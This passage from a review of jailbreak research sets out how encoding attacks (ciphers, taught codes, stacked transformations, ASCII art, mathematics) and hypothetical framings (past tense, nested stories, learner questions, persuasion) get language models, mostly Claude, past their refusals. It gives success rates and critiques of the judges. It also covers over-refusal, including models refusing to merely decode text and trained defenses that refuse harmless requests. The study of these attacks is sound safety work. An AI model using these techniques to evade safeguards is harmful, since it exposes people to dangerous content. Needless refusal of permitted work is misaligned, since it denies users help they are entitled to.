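They then repeated the test with 100 harmful instructions per cipher. The task was still only to decode the instructions, not to carry them out. The table shows how Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the three ciphers it could read. Word overlap gives partial credit when some of the wording is right.

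| Cipher | Exact, harmless texts | Exact, harmful instructions | Word overlap, harmless | Word overlap, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 99% | 64% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Morse | 95% | 61% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Atbash | 90% | 58% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

For Caesar and Morse, word overlap fell about as far as exact decoding did, as it would if the model had refused to decode roughly a third of the harmful texts. For Atbash, word overlap fell much less, so most of the new failures were probably small errors. The harmful texts may also have been harder to decode for reasons unrelated to harm, but GPT-4o decoded harmful and harmless Morse equally often (86%), which makes this less likely.

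Maskey and colleagues count these refusals as over-refusal, because decoding a sentence does not mean obeying it. The refusals are also evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety training applied to text in at least two common codes, since the model could read the encoded text and did not ignore what it said.

### Familiar and unfamiliar codes

If developers include well-known codes in safety training, an unfamiliar code should work better than a familiar one that the model reads equally well. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, tested this on four models, none of them from Anthropic. They encoded 50 AdvBench requests in various ways and recorded both how often each model decoded the request and how often a judge, GPT-4o-mini, found the answer harmful. These are the results for GPT-4o:

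| Code | Request decoded | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100% | 10% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 24% |
| Leetspeak (digits for letters) | 92% | 24% |
| Each word spelled backward | 94% | 40% |
| Invented code that swaps words | 98% | 40% |
| Invented code based on a grid | 42% | 36% |
| Shift along the keyboard | 6% | 16% |

GPT-4o decoded all 50 Base64 requests but gave a harmful answer to only 5. With the word-swapping code, which came with its own key, it decoded 49 and gave a harmful answer to 20. Decoding ability cannot explain that difference, so Base64 must have set off refusals more often. Handa and colleagues conclude that developers had added common codes to safety training. That is plausible, but they could not inspect the training data, so their evidence is as indirect as Wei and colleagues'.

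The last row shows that an attack can succeed even when the model doesn't fully decode the prompt. GPT-4o decoded three of the keyboard-shift requests correctly but gave eight harmful answers. Handa and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models often recovered part of a sentence and inferred the rest. The judge may also have wrongly marked some of the extra answers as harmful.

Encoding can weaken an attack. Each prompt in this experiment also contained a sentence that nudged the model toward a harmful answer. Without encoding, that sentence never worked on GPT-4o, but it worked on 48% of requests to the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. On that model, every code except word-swapping lowered the rate, in some cases to 6%. When a model rarely refuses, a code has few refusals to get past, and the attack can still fail because the model doesn't understand the encoded request.

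Using two codes, one on top of the other, raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 40% to 78%. The other three models could not decode the doubled codes.

*FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024) reports comparable figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from tests of older attacks alongside its own on 50 AdvBench requests. SelfCipher, which presents the conversation as a cipher task, succeeded on none of them, and CodeChameleon, which presents the request as a programming task, succeeded on 22%.

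### Text drawn in characters

An attacker can also draw letters in ASCII art instead of replacing them, building each large letter from small characters such as asterisks. A person sees a word, but the model receives rows of punctuation. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) drew only the word most likely to cause a refusal and left the rest of the request in plain English.

The models were bad at reading the drawings. Claude 2, the Anthropic model in the test, identified 11% of single drawn characters and 0.25% of strings of two to four characters. GPT-4 did best, with 25% and 3%. The attack still worked on some requests because the plain part of a sentence helps the model guess the missing word. For example, a model can guess the last word of "The capital of France is Paris" without reading the drawing that replaces it.

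Jiang and colleagues blame safety training that treats text only as words with meanings and never as shapes. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, object that models generally cannot read the shapes either, and that the original prompts guided the model through the decoding in detail. They think any puzzle that leads the model to work out the forbidden word itself would work as well as a drawing. They tried ten kinds of puzzle on six models from companies other than Anthropic. Riddles and short programs often worked best, while the Caesar and Atbash ciphers worked less well.

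Berezin and colleagues also varied how much help the prompt gave with the puzzle. Some models were most vulnerable when the prompt gave no hints, and others when it explained the solution. This fits the idea that the attack works within a range of puzzle difficulty that differs by model. The experiment covered only four harmful topics, so its success rates are weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

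Liu and colleagues report that the ArtPrompt attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0% in one table and 18% (nine of fifty requests) in another, apparently because they used two judges. One searches replies for stock refusal phrases, and the other is a language model that reads the whole reply.

### Requests restated as mathematics

A user can also rewrite a request as a mathematics problem. For example, if F is the set of Anna's friends and B is the set of people who own bicycles, the question "Which of Anna's friends owns a bicycle?" becomes a request for an element of both F and B. Unlike a strict cipher, this encoding has no fixed rule for recovering the original sentence, so the model has to work out what the symbols stand for.

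Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, had GPT-4o rewrite 120 harmful questions in this way, with set theory, abstract algebra and formal logic. They sent each problem once to each model and asked for a solution with a concrete illustration. The share of the 120 questions that received a harmful answer was as follows:

| Model | Attack success rate |
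|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% |

On average, the models tested gave harmful answers to only about 1% of the plain questions. The study dates from September 2024, a month before Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it tested the June version of that model.

These are high rates for a single attempt. One reason may be that only the prompt is encoded. The model answers in ordinary language, so it writes as fluently as usual. The attack also depends on mathematical ability, which developers want to increase, and safety training is unlikely to contain many harmful requests written as set theory.

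Bethany and colleagues also base an explanation on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average similarity between a question and its mathematical version was 0.27, where 1 would mean that the two embeddings point in the same direction. This confirms that the two texts look very different, but the embeddings came from a small separate model, so they are not evidence of how Claude processes either text.

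The experiment also lacks a control for the extra instructions in the mathematical prompts, because the researchers compared them with plain questions that had none. Some of the effect may come from the request for a concrete illustration rather than from the mathematics. The researchers scored the replies with the HarmBench classifier, which agreed with human raters on 87 of 100 sampled replies. An error rate of that size cannot explain a rise from 1% to 66% or more, but it makes small differences between models unreliable, such as the four-question gap between Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

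### Teaching the model a new code

In 2023, researchers reported that invented ciphers did not work as jailbreaks, because the models of the time could not decode them. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, got around this limit by teaching the code within the prompt. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues whose attack drew 392 replies per request.)

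A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from letters to other letters or to numbers. The attack picks a mapping at random, explains it to the model, and shows it harmless sentences translated into the code. Then it sends the harmful request in that code. The model replies in the same code, a program translates the reply back into English, and a second model corrects small spelling mistakes. The method relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training.

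There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, so no developer can cover each one in safety training. If one random code fails, the attacker can try another. The attacker can also adjust the code's difficulty, for instance by changing only some of the letters, to look for the level that works best on each model.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues combined eleven known encodings, including Base64, Morse code, ROT13 and ASCII art. They counted the combination as successful on a request if any of the eleven worked. They tested it on the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set and 50 from AdvBench.

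| Requests and attack | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, eleven known encodings | 39.7% | 27.8% | 20.9% |
| HarmBench, taught code, up to 20 attempts | 82.1% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| AdvBench, eleven known encodings | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench, taught code | 92% | 94% | 94% |

On AdvBench, the taught code had up to 21 attempts per request on Haiku, 6 on Opus and 9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

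None of the eleven encodings worked on Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for any of the fifty AdvBench requests, whereas Base64 alone had worked on 38% of a different set of requests to Claude v1.3. Anthropic's safety training for the newer models evidently covered short, plainly harmful requests in well-known codes, though it may or may not have included such codes directly.

The higher rates on HarmBench are probably due more to the requests than to the codes. Models may be less likely to refuse some of its copyright and contextual requests, encoded or not. The main comparison has no row for plain requests, so the rates of 20.9% to 39.7% could include requests that the models would have answered without any code.

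The taught code also got more attempts on HarmBench than the known encodings, 20 compared with 11. Repeated attempts more than doubled the success rate of a single attempt on every model. But a single random code did better than the older attacks on most models, so the extra attempts do not explain the whole gap. Two attacks in which one language model rewrites a request to get it past another had success rates of at most 18.1% on any of the three Claude models.

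Each prompt was 25,000 to 50,000 tokens long because it had to teach the model a code, which rules out models that can read only short prompts. Searching for the best difficulty was expensive, so Huang and colleagues did this mainly on cheaper models, using 35 requests from HarmBench itself.

Huang and colleagues showed that the Claude 3 models can learn ciphers from the prompt alone. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* later reports that newer frontier models can too.

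### How the taught code fails, and what it costs the model

Huang and colleagues sorted the unsuccessful replies from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini into three main kinds: standard refusals, incoherent replies that often repeated a word or phrase over and over, and short, empty replies, such as a repetition of the request followed by an offer to help.

When most letters kept their normal values, the models could read the request easily and often refused. As more letters changed, refusals fell to zero and the success rate rose. Beyond a certain point, incoherent and empty replies replaced successful ones until the success rate also fell to zero. These measurements show the same trade-off as the formula above. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies, so the share of each type is approximate.

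A code can also reduce the model's general ability. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving models MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, in the taught codes. Scores fell steadily as the codes became harder, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not function in the hardest ones they tried. This loss in answer quality is called a jailbreak tax. A code hard enough to prevent every refusal may also make most of the model's answers useless to an attacker.

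For the Claude models, the attack worked best at a middle level of difficulty, where the model had lost some of its ability but not most of it. Huang and colleagues report that, when each model was tested at the setting where the attack worked best on it, the most capable model in a family had both the highest attack success rate and the highest MMLU score. They conclude that such attacks grow stronger as models improve. Their main results only partly support this. On HarmBench, Opus was less vulnerable than the smaller Haiku. The attack also succeeded less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o-mini for both sets of requests (59.1% versus 64.1%, and 66% versus 88%). The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a more capable model can follow harder codes and give more competent answers in them.

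### Overload or unfamiliarity?

Huang and colleagues propose computational overload as the reason a code taught to the model weakens refusals. The model has a limited amount of computation to translate the request, work out an answer, translate the answer back and judge whether the request is harmful. If translation takes up too much of it, the model does the other tasks less well, including judging harm. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization does not quite fit a random code, because the model did not learn the code in pretraining.

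The fall in MMLU scores supports this account, since it shows that the codes use up ability the model needs for other tasks. But a harder code is also less like anything in safety training. Difficulty and unfamiliarity increased together in these experiments, so the results cannot show which one weakened the refusals.

A code that is new to the model but easy to decode would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of overload. Handa and colleagues' word-swapping code comes close. GPT-4o decoded it almost perfectly, which suggests that decoding was easy, yet it gave harmful answers four times as often as with Base64. Unfamiliarity therefore seems able to weaken refusals without much overload, at least in GPT-4o. The reverse test would use a code that is common in safety training but hard to decode. If refusals weakened there too, overload would have to be part of the explanation.

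If the problem is unfamiliarity, developers might teach a model to refuse harmful requests in new codes by training it on a wider range of codes. If the problem is overload, more examples may help less than letting the model decode the request before responding.

### Stacked transformations

An attacker can also combine existing codes into new ones. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) assembled twenty ways of transforming text, including classical ciphers, Base64, reversed spelling and computer formats, and applied several in a row. For example, spelling "cat" backward gives "tac", and shifting each letter forward by three then gives "wdf". Huang used only reversible transformations so that a program could decode the replies.

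If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are three transformations, a stack of them turns a text s into

g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s)))

and undoing them in the opposite order recovers s. Twenty transformations give 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples without repeats. Some of these make no sense, but Huang estimates that thousands remain.

The attack tried up to 25 random stacks on each of HarmBench's 320 test requests, and a request counted as jailbroken if any stack worked. It succeeded on 83.8% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% to Claude 3 Haiku and 91.2% to Claude 3 Opus. A single random stack had a low success rate, so these results depend heavily on retrying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7% would be enough to reach 83.8% within 25 attempts.

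Stacking may not have added much. Huang also tried the twenty transformations one at a time, and together they did about as well as a similar number of random stacks. Many were weak individually, but they succeeded on different requests. Huang infers that they exploit different weaknesses. If so, a defense against one transformation would not protect against the others. Chance could produce part of this pattern, since a request tried twenty times is more likely to succeed at least once. Repeating one transformation twenty times, with some randomness in the replies, would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

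### The effect of the judge

The two HarmBench studies used the same requests and similar numbers of attempts, but they counted successes differently. In both, GPT-4o-mini judged each reply using HarmBench's instructions. Its verdict was final in the study of stacked transformations, while in the study of taught codes, people checked every reply it had marked as harmful and kept only those that were practical, relevant, severe in their potential harm, factually correct and specific. For copyright requests, an attempt to produce the protected text was enough.

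Huang and colleagues added the human check because they found that a language model alone produced a high proportion of false positives. Repeated attempts make this problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags only 2% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 25 harmless replies for about 40% of requests. The rates of 83.8% to 91.2% are therefore probably too high, although the study doesn't show by how much.

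People checked only the replies that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, so they could remove false positives but not find harmful replies it had missed. Because of this and the strict definition of harm, the rates for the taught code are more likely to be too low than too high.

The judges may also explain part of the large difference between the studies' results for ordinary codes. Eleven known encodings worked on 20.9% of the HarmBench requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when people checked the answers. Twenty transformations, including many of the same encodings, did about as well as the random stacks when GPT-4o-mini alone judged the answers. The second set was also larger and used different prompts, which could account for some of the gap.

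The studies also disagree on which Claude model is the most vulnerable, so a model's resistance to one kind of code is a poor guide to its resistance to another. With taught codes on HarmBench, attacks succeeded most often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and least often against Opus. Stacked codes reversed that order. Haiku was the most vulnerable of the three to mathematics and to known encodings.

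## How does a hypothetical scenario get past a refusal?

A hypothetical scenario leaves a request in plain language but changes its apparent purpose. The model may treat the request as one from a novelist, a student or a historian, and answer it. A very small change can be enough. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote requests as questions about the past, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 25% or 53% of them, depending on which judge scored the answers.

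### Four framings

Researchers use "role-play" and "hypothetical" loosely, for at least four different framings. To tell them apart, suppose again that a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

| Framing | Harmless example | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted persona | Play a librarian who has no rule against spoilers, and name the murderer. | The speaker |
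| Fiction | Write a scene in which two readers argue about who did it. | The distance from real action, and the apparent purpose |
| Academic or learning question | How does the author plant the clues that point to the culprit? | The apparent purpose |
| Another time or world | How did the book's first readers work out the ending? | The distance from real action |

A persona prompt has the model answer as someone without its rules, without giving a reason why anyone would want the answer. It usually has to mention the rules to set them aside, which makes it easy to recognize. Developers can collect such prompts and train models to refuse them, and most role-play prompts had already failed on Claude v1.3 in 2023.

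In a fictional scenario, the model writes the story and a character provides the information. The purpose seems to be entertainment, and nobody in the real world appears to be about to act. But accurate instructions are as usable in a character's dialogue as in a manual.

A request framed as an academic question is still about the real world, but it suggests that the person wants to understand something rather than do it. Setting the act in the past, or in a world with different laws, makes the question seem to be about something finished or impossible.

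Prompts often combine these framings. For example, a film script in which a student asks a historian how people once did something uses three at once. Studies that group the framings under one heading therefore cannot show which one had the effect.

### Personas and hypotheticals on seven small models

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, measured personas separately from the other framings. They sent five kinds of prompt to seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using fifty prompts of each kind per model. The table shows the share of prompts that received a reply that Phi-4, a language model, classified as fully or partly harmful. One model, Mistral-7B, answered 46% of the plain requests, so the last column excludes it.

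| Kind of prompt | All seven models | Without Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| Unrestricted persona | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Hypothetical framing | 53.4% | 46.7% |
| Encoded or garbled request | 62.3% | 60.7% |

Personas did little better than plain requests, while hypothetical framing worked on about half the prompts. The success rate for hypothetical framing ranged from 18% on Llama-3-8B to 94% on Mistral-7B. The study grouped fictional, educational and what-if prompts as "hypothetical", so its results can't be used to compare those three framings with one another.

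The rates are probably much too high. Phi-4, the judge, rated only 2.6% of all replies fully harmful, so about nine in ten of the counted successes were partial, with answers that were incomplete or full of warnings. Nobody has validated Phi-4's ratings against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found far less harm. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models tested, and it saw only the first 500 characters of each reply. Niloy and Rahaman call their main result provisional. They also do not say whether each kind of prompt disguised the same underlying requests, so some of the gap between personas and hypotheticals could come from easier requests.

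### How this differs from encoding

The model does not have to decode a hypothetical scenario, so the attack depends only on whether the model refuses. The attacker does not have to find an encoding of the right difficulty for the model, and the model answers in ordinary language. This may be why hypothetical framing works even on small models that cannot follow a cipher.

Some evidence suggests that a framing changes how a model judges intent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer and show the user a summary of their reasoning. In successful attacks, the summary described the request as potentially harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical.

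Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, found the same kind of reasoning in a filter. They had language models score requests from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and explain each score. GPT-5 gave a 4 to a past-tense question about extortion, and its explanation was that the question showed an academic or educational interest. This supports the account but doesn't prove it, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its score.

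Framing also makes jailbreak success harder to measure. Reversing a strict cipher recovers the original request, but framing may turn the request into a different question. A good answer to "How does the author plant the clues?" might never name the murderer, and a history of burglary may not help anyone commit one. Such an answer is a jailbreak under Wei and colleagues' definition only if it also answers the original request. A judge who looks for harmful-sounding content can miss that difference and overstate the success rate.

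### Stories within stories

*DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known fictional attack. The prompt asks for a story whose characters make up stories of their own, several levels deep, and the characters' dialogue supplies the requested information. In a harmless version, a playwright in a novel might write a play about bakers who work out a recipe for bread, so that the request for the recipe becomes a detail of the plot.

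The design was inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants were willing to give apparently dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The comparison remains untested, since Li and colleagues varied the number of characters, the number of levels and the type of scene, but not the authority of the person giving the instructions.

They also offer a simpler, two-part explanation. Models have learned from many texts in which people do harmful things, so when a request is framed as a plot, a model may continue the plot. Models may also be poor at judging moral consequences in an abstract setting, and so follow the surface instruction to write a story.

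The results are easy to misread, because Li and colleagues report average harm scores as percentages. A judge, GPT-4, scored each reply from 1 to 5, where 1 is a refusal and 5 is full compliance. A result of 20% therefore means that the model refused everything. These are the scores for the nested story on a set of AdvBench requests:

| Model | Reported percentage | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
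| Vicuna-7B | 71.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 42.8% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 2.1 |

On this scale, a warning or some general information scores 2. An average of 2.1 may come from many refusals and a few complete answers, or from many vague answers, so it cannot be converted into a success rate.

The same attack mostly failed on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, where the three OpenAI models scored between 22.2% and 22.8%. The scores rose to between 42.0% and 69.9% when a second language model asked further questions about the story. So on these requests, the story did little by itself and mainly set up the follow-up questions.

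On AdvBench, a story with several nested levels worked better than a single-level one, and the full design worked better than any of its parts. With too many levels, the models sometimes lost track of the original aim, although an ordinary story is far from that limit. Very hard ciphers fail in a similar way.

### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion made the smallest change to the requests of any study here. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, covering ten categories of harm, as questions about what people did in the past. They sent up to twenty versions of each request and counted it as jailbroken if any version got an unsafe answer. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

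Three judges scored the replies. The table shows the share of the 100 requests that succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study dates from July 2024, so the model was the June version.

| Judge | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0% | 25% | 1% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 8% | 61% | 26% |

GPT-4 rated twice as many answers unsafe as Llama did. Llama's instructions were to count an answer as unsafe only if it gave specific details, so some of the answers that only GPT-4 counted may have been vague. Llama's 25% may therefore be the better estimate of how often the answers contain usable information.

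The future-tense questions also had twenty attempts each but reached only 5%, so repeated attempts alone can't explain the result, and the tense itself must matter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was unusual in that respect. GPT-4 judged that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 88% of requests in the past tense and 61% in the future tense. The appendix prints the past-tense rewriting instructions in place of the future-tense ones, presumably by mistake, so the exact wording of the future-tense instructions is uncertain.

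Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons for the difference. Safety training may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events than about the past, or models may treat questions about the past as less harmful than questions about plans. Either would fit the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused nearly all questions about what someone might do but answered many about what someone had done.

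On most of the models, the attack succeeded on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but on fewer about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers think requests in the second group contain more words that trigger a refusal regardless of tense. The attack also had trouble with very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that glorifies a particular event, because a question about the past is an awkward way to ask for a new piece of writing.

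Andriushchenko and Flammarion class the method as mismatched generalization. Their fine-tuning experiment supports this, since it showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse past-tense requests but had not been taught to. They trained the model to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%.

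### Questions from a curious learner

*A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HILL, a method that turns harmful instructions into questions a student might ask. It replaces a command to produce something with questions about what it is and how it works, and asks for detail. For a harmless example, "Write a plan for winning at chess with an opening trap" might become "What is an opening trap, and why does it work?" HILL's prompts averaged 25 words, compared with 81 for the persuasive prompts in the same study.

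The test used 50 AdvBench requests and 22 models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, but no Claude 3 models. Claude Sonnet 4 answered none of the plain requests. Its replies to the learning questions were counted as successes 98% of the time by a search for refusal phrases and 96% of the time by GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 was the most resistant model, at 18%.

Both judges use lenient criteria. The phrase search counts any reply that does not look like a refusal as a success, and GPT-5 was instructed to accept any content related to the original malicious goal. A good encyclopedia article on a dangerous subject might meet GPT-5's standard. GPT-4 also rated the practicality of successful answers from twelve vulnerable models on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.38. The answers therefore tended to have some practical content, but the high success rates do not mean attackers got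 everything they asked for.

Luo and colleagues also tried different hypothetical labels. Some prompts mentioned academic curiosity, others mentioned a film or history, and some had no label. The success rates changed little, so most of the effect evidently came from turning a command into a learner's question. The label's small contribution may explain why it can fail when placed before an undisguised instruction.

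### Persuasion without a story

Persuasive rewording is close to these framings, but it gives the model a reason to help and does not need an imaginary setting or role. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields, including appeals to logic, expert endorsement, flattery, emotional appeals and false promises. A user might say that a doctor recommended asking, or that the answer would comfort a grieving relative.

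Zeng and colleagues distinguish persuasion from role-play and imaginary scenes, which they regard as unusual instructions. People use persuasion in ordinary conversation, so users might jailbreak a model this way without meaning to.

To produce persuasive prompts in bulk, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples. Given a request and the name of a technique, the fine-tuned model wrote a persuasive version of the request. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, which is a stricter rule than in most of the other studies. The researchers first tested all 40 techniques on GPT-3.5, then retrained the rewriting model on the prompts that had worked. When they then tried one technique after another on each request, the success rate within ten trials exceeded 92% on Llama 2 (7B), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

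Those models are from 2023, and the figure depends on repeated trials. In a later test by Luo and colleagues, with GPT-5 as the judge, persuasive prompts worked on 54% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 96% for the learning questions. One possible reason is that a long justification draws attention to the need for one, while a short question from a student contains no excuse to be suspicious of. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

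### Scenarios and ciphers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison between scenarios and encoded prompts on a Claude 3 class model. The team, which is not the one that designed DeepInception, wrote 320 requests for malicious software, disguised each in eleven ways, and sent the resulting 3,520 prompts to 29 models, including the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

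That model refused 76.25% of the requests when they were undisguised and answered nearly a quarter of them, so a method that lowers refusals to 70% has little effect. The table gives the refusal rate for most of the methods and the quality of the answers that were not refusals. Quality runs from 1, for an incoherent or irrelevant reply, to 4, for complete and working code. Each average in the last column is the method's overall score, in which refusals count as zero, divided by the share of replies that were not refusals.

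| Method | Refused | Quality of other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 76.3% | 3.7 |
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 56.6% | 2.8 |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 3.6 |
| Rewriting by a language model (MasterKey) | 84.9% | 3.6 |
| Harmless-sounding synonyms | 50.1% | 3.5 |
| Cipher conversation (CipherChat) | 81.6% | 1.1 |
| Word-substitution cipher | 67.8% | 3.7 |
| Key word drawn in characters (ArtPrompt) | 35.0% | 3.6 |
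| Letters hidden in harmless sentences (DRA) | 18.0% | 3.4 |

The nested story lowered refusals by about twenty percentage points and did better than both ciphers. ArtPrompt and DRA, which hide the wording of the request like the ciphers, did much better than the story. On this model, the specific method therefore mattered more than whether it used a scenario or an encoding.

The story also produced worse code than most of the other methods. Its answers scored 2.8 on average, between a description without code and a description with brief, flawed code. Characters in a story can talk about a program without anyone writing it. The few replies to CipherChat that were not refusals were mostly irrelevant, so that method failed almost completely.

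MasterKey's prompts drew more refusals than the plain requests did. According to Luo and colleagues, the public version of this tool produces role-play commands. If the malware study used that version, its result is further evidence that an obvious role-play can make a model more likely to refuse. Persuasion made almost no difference, although Li and colleagues apparently did not retry it as Zeng and colleagues did.

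A difference of a few points between the refusal rates for disguised and plain requests means little. The rates for disguised requests are averages over three judges, whose overall refusal rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 56.7% to 68.7%. The rates for plain requests may come from only one judge, since they all correspond to whole numbers out of 320. When three experts labeled 300 replies, the judges' verdicts on refusal matched theirs between 74% and 90% of the time.

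The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent. According to the text, Claude is weakest against code injection, which presents a request as part of a program, but in the tables it refused 39.3% of those prompts, a higher rate than for ArtPrompt or DRA. The column for DRA is headed "D.A." and the one for DeepInception "D.I.", which makes them easy to confuse. The average refusal rate under attack for all models is 39.92% in the abstract and 49.65% in the tables.

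### Why not refuse every such request?

A developer could stop most of these attacks by training a model to refuse any question framed in these ways, but the model would then refuse novelists and teachers too.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested each fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of refusals in the training examples | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
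|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The version that stopped every attack also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The researchers point out that a larger and more varied set of examples would probably improve this trade-off. The easiest way to learn to refuse the attacks was evidently to refuse more requests in general.

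One defense against DeepInception places examples of refusals in the prompt. With this defense, GPT-4 went back to refusing nearly every nested story, but models also declined ordinary requests to write a story.

A model can refuse harmless requests more often than disguised harmful ones. Luo and colleagues made their 50 harmful requests safe by adding a negation or replacing the dangerous object with a harmless one, such as a bomb-shaped cake. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 74% of these safe requests and 98% of the harmful requests disguised as learning questions. It seems to have reacted to alarming words in the safe requests and missed the purpose of the harmful ones. When instructed to put safety before helpfulness, it answered only 20% of the learning questions, but also only 56% of the safe requests.

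### Can wording reveal intent?

All of these attacks rely on a resemblance to innocent requests. Xu and colleagues studied that resemblance by placing a filter in front of eleven models, none of them from Anthropic. The filter was a second copy of the model under attack, with instructions to score how likely a request was to seek harmful output. It had no description of particular jailbreaks. The researchers then sent 100 harmful requests in each of several disguises. These are averages over the eleven models:

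| Disguise | Harmful answer without filter | Passed the filter | Harmful answer with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 57% | 75% | 43% |
| Writing a novel | 54% | 50% | 35% |
| Preparing safety training | 16% | 53% | 9% |
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 52% | 3% | 2% |
| Cipher (CipherChat) | 49% | 16% | 10% |
| "Developer mode" persona | 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Without the filter, the nested story and the plain novel-writing prompt worked about equally well. The filter stopped nearly all the nested stories but only half of the novel-writing prompts. Both are fiction, so the difference came from how strange the prompt looked. The prompts disguised as safety training passed the filter as often as the novel-writing prompts but rarely got a harmful answer, so looking innocent is not enough to make a model comply.

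The language models also rated how closely each type of prompt resembled a normal request, and the types with higher ratings generally passed more often. Xu and colleagues describe this as an association. They did not vary resemblance on its own, and no human checked the ratings.

They also argue more generally that a system that receives only the text of a prompt can't distinguish between people who type the same thing. If a worried parent and a swindler ask the same question about common scams, the system must either answer both or refuse both, and either choice will be wrong for one of them. A more intelligent model faces the same limit, since the missing information is not in the prompt.

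The best policy then depends on who sends such questions and what the answer can do. Let q be the share of senders who intend harm, B the benefit of an answer to an honest sender, and H the harm from an answer to a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − q) × B > q × H

If one sender in a hundred is malicious, answering is worthwhile as long as the harm a malicious sender can do with the answer is at most 99 times the benefit to an honest one. An answer about common scams probably passes that test, but an answer about a weapon that could kill thousands would not, even if nearly everyone who asked were honest.

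People seem to weigh the stakes similarly. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people whether a model should respond to seven ambiguous questions, each given with an innocent reason for asking. About half favored a response to the questions about manipulation in relationships (49.5%), scams (53.7%), burglary (47.4%) and theft of personal data (56.9%). Only 23.2% favored answering one about how hackers had broken into a website, and 12.6% one about a bomb made in a school laboratory. Two thirds also said a model had refused them something they considered legitimate.

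If the argument holds, safety training on the wording of requests cannot eliminate both harmful answers and over-refusal. Developers would have to decide how much of each to accept for each subject. They could also consider the rest of the conversation or what they know about the user, although Xu and colleagues did not test whether this helps. Or they could control what the model says instead of whether it answers. A model can explain how to recognize a scam without writing a script for one, and that reply is suitable for both the parent and the swindler.

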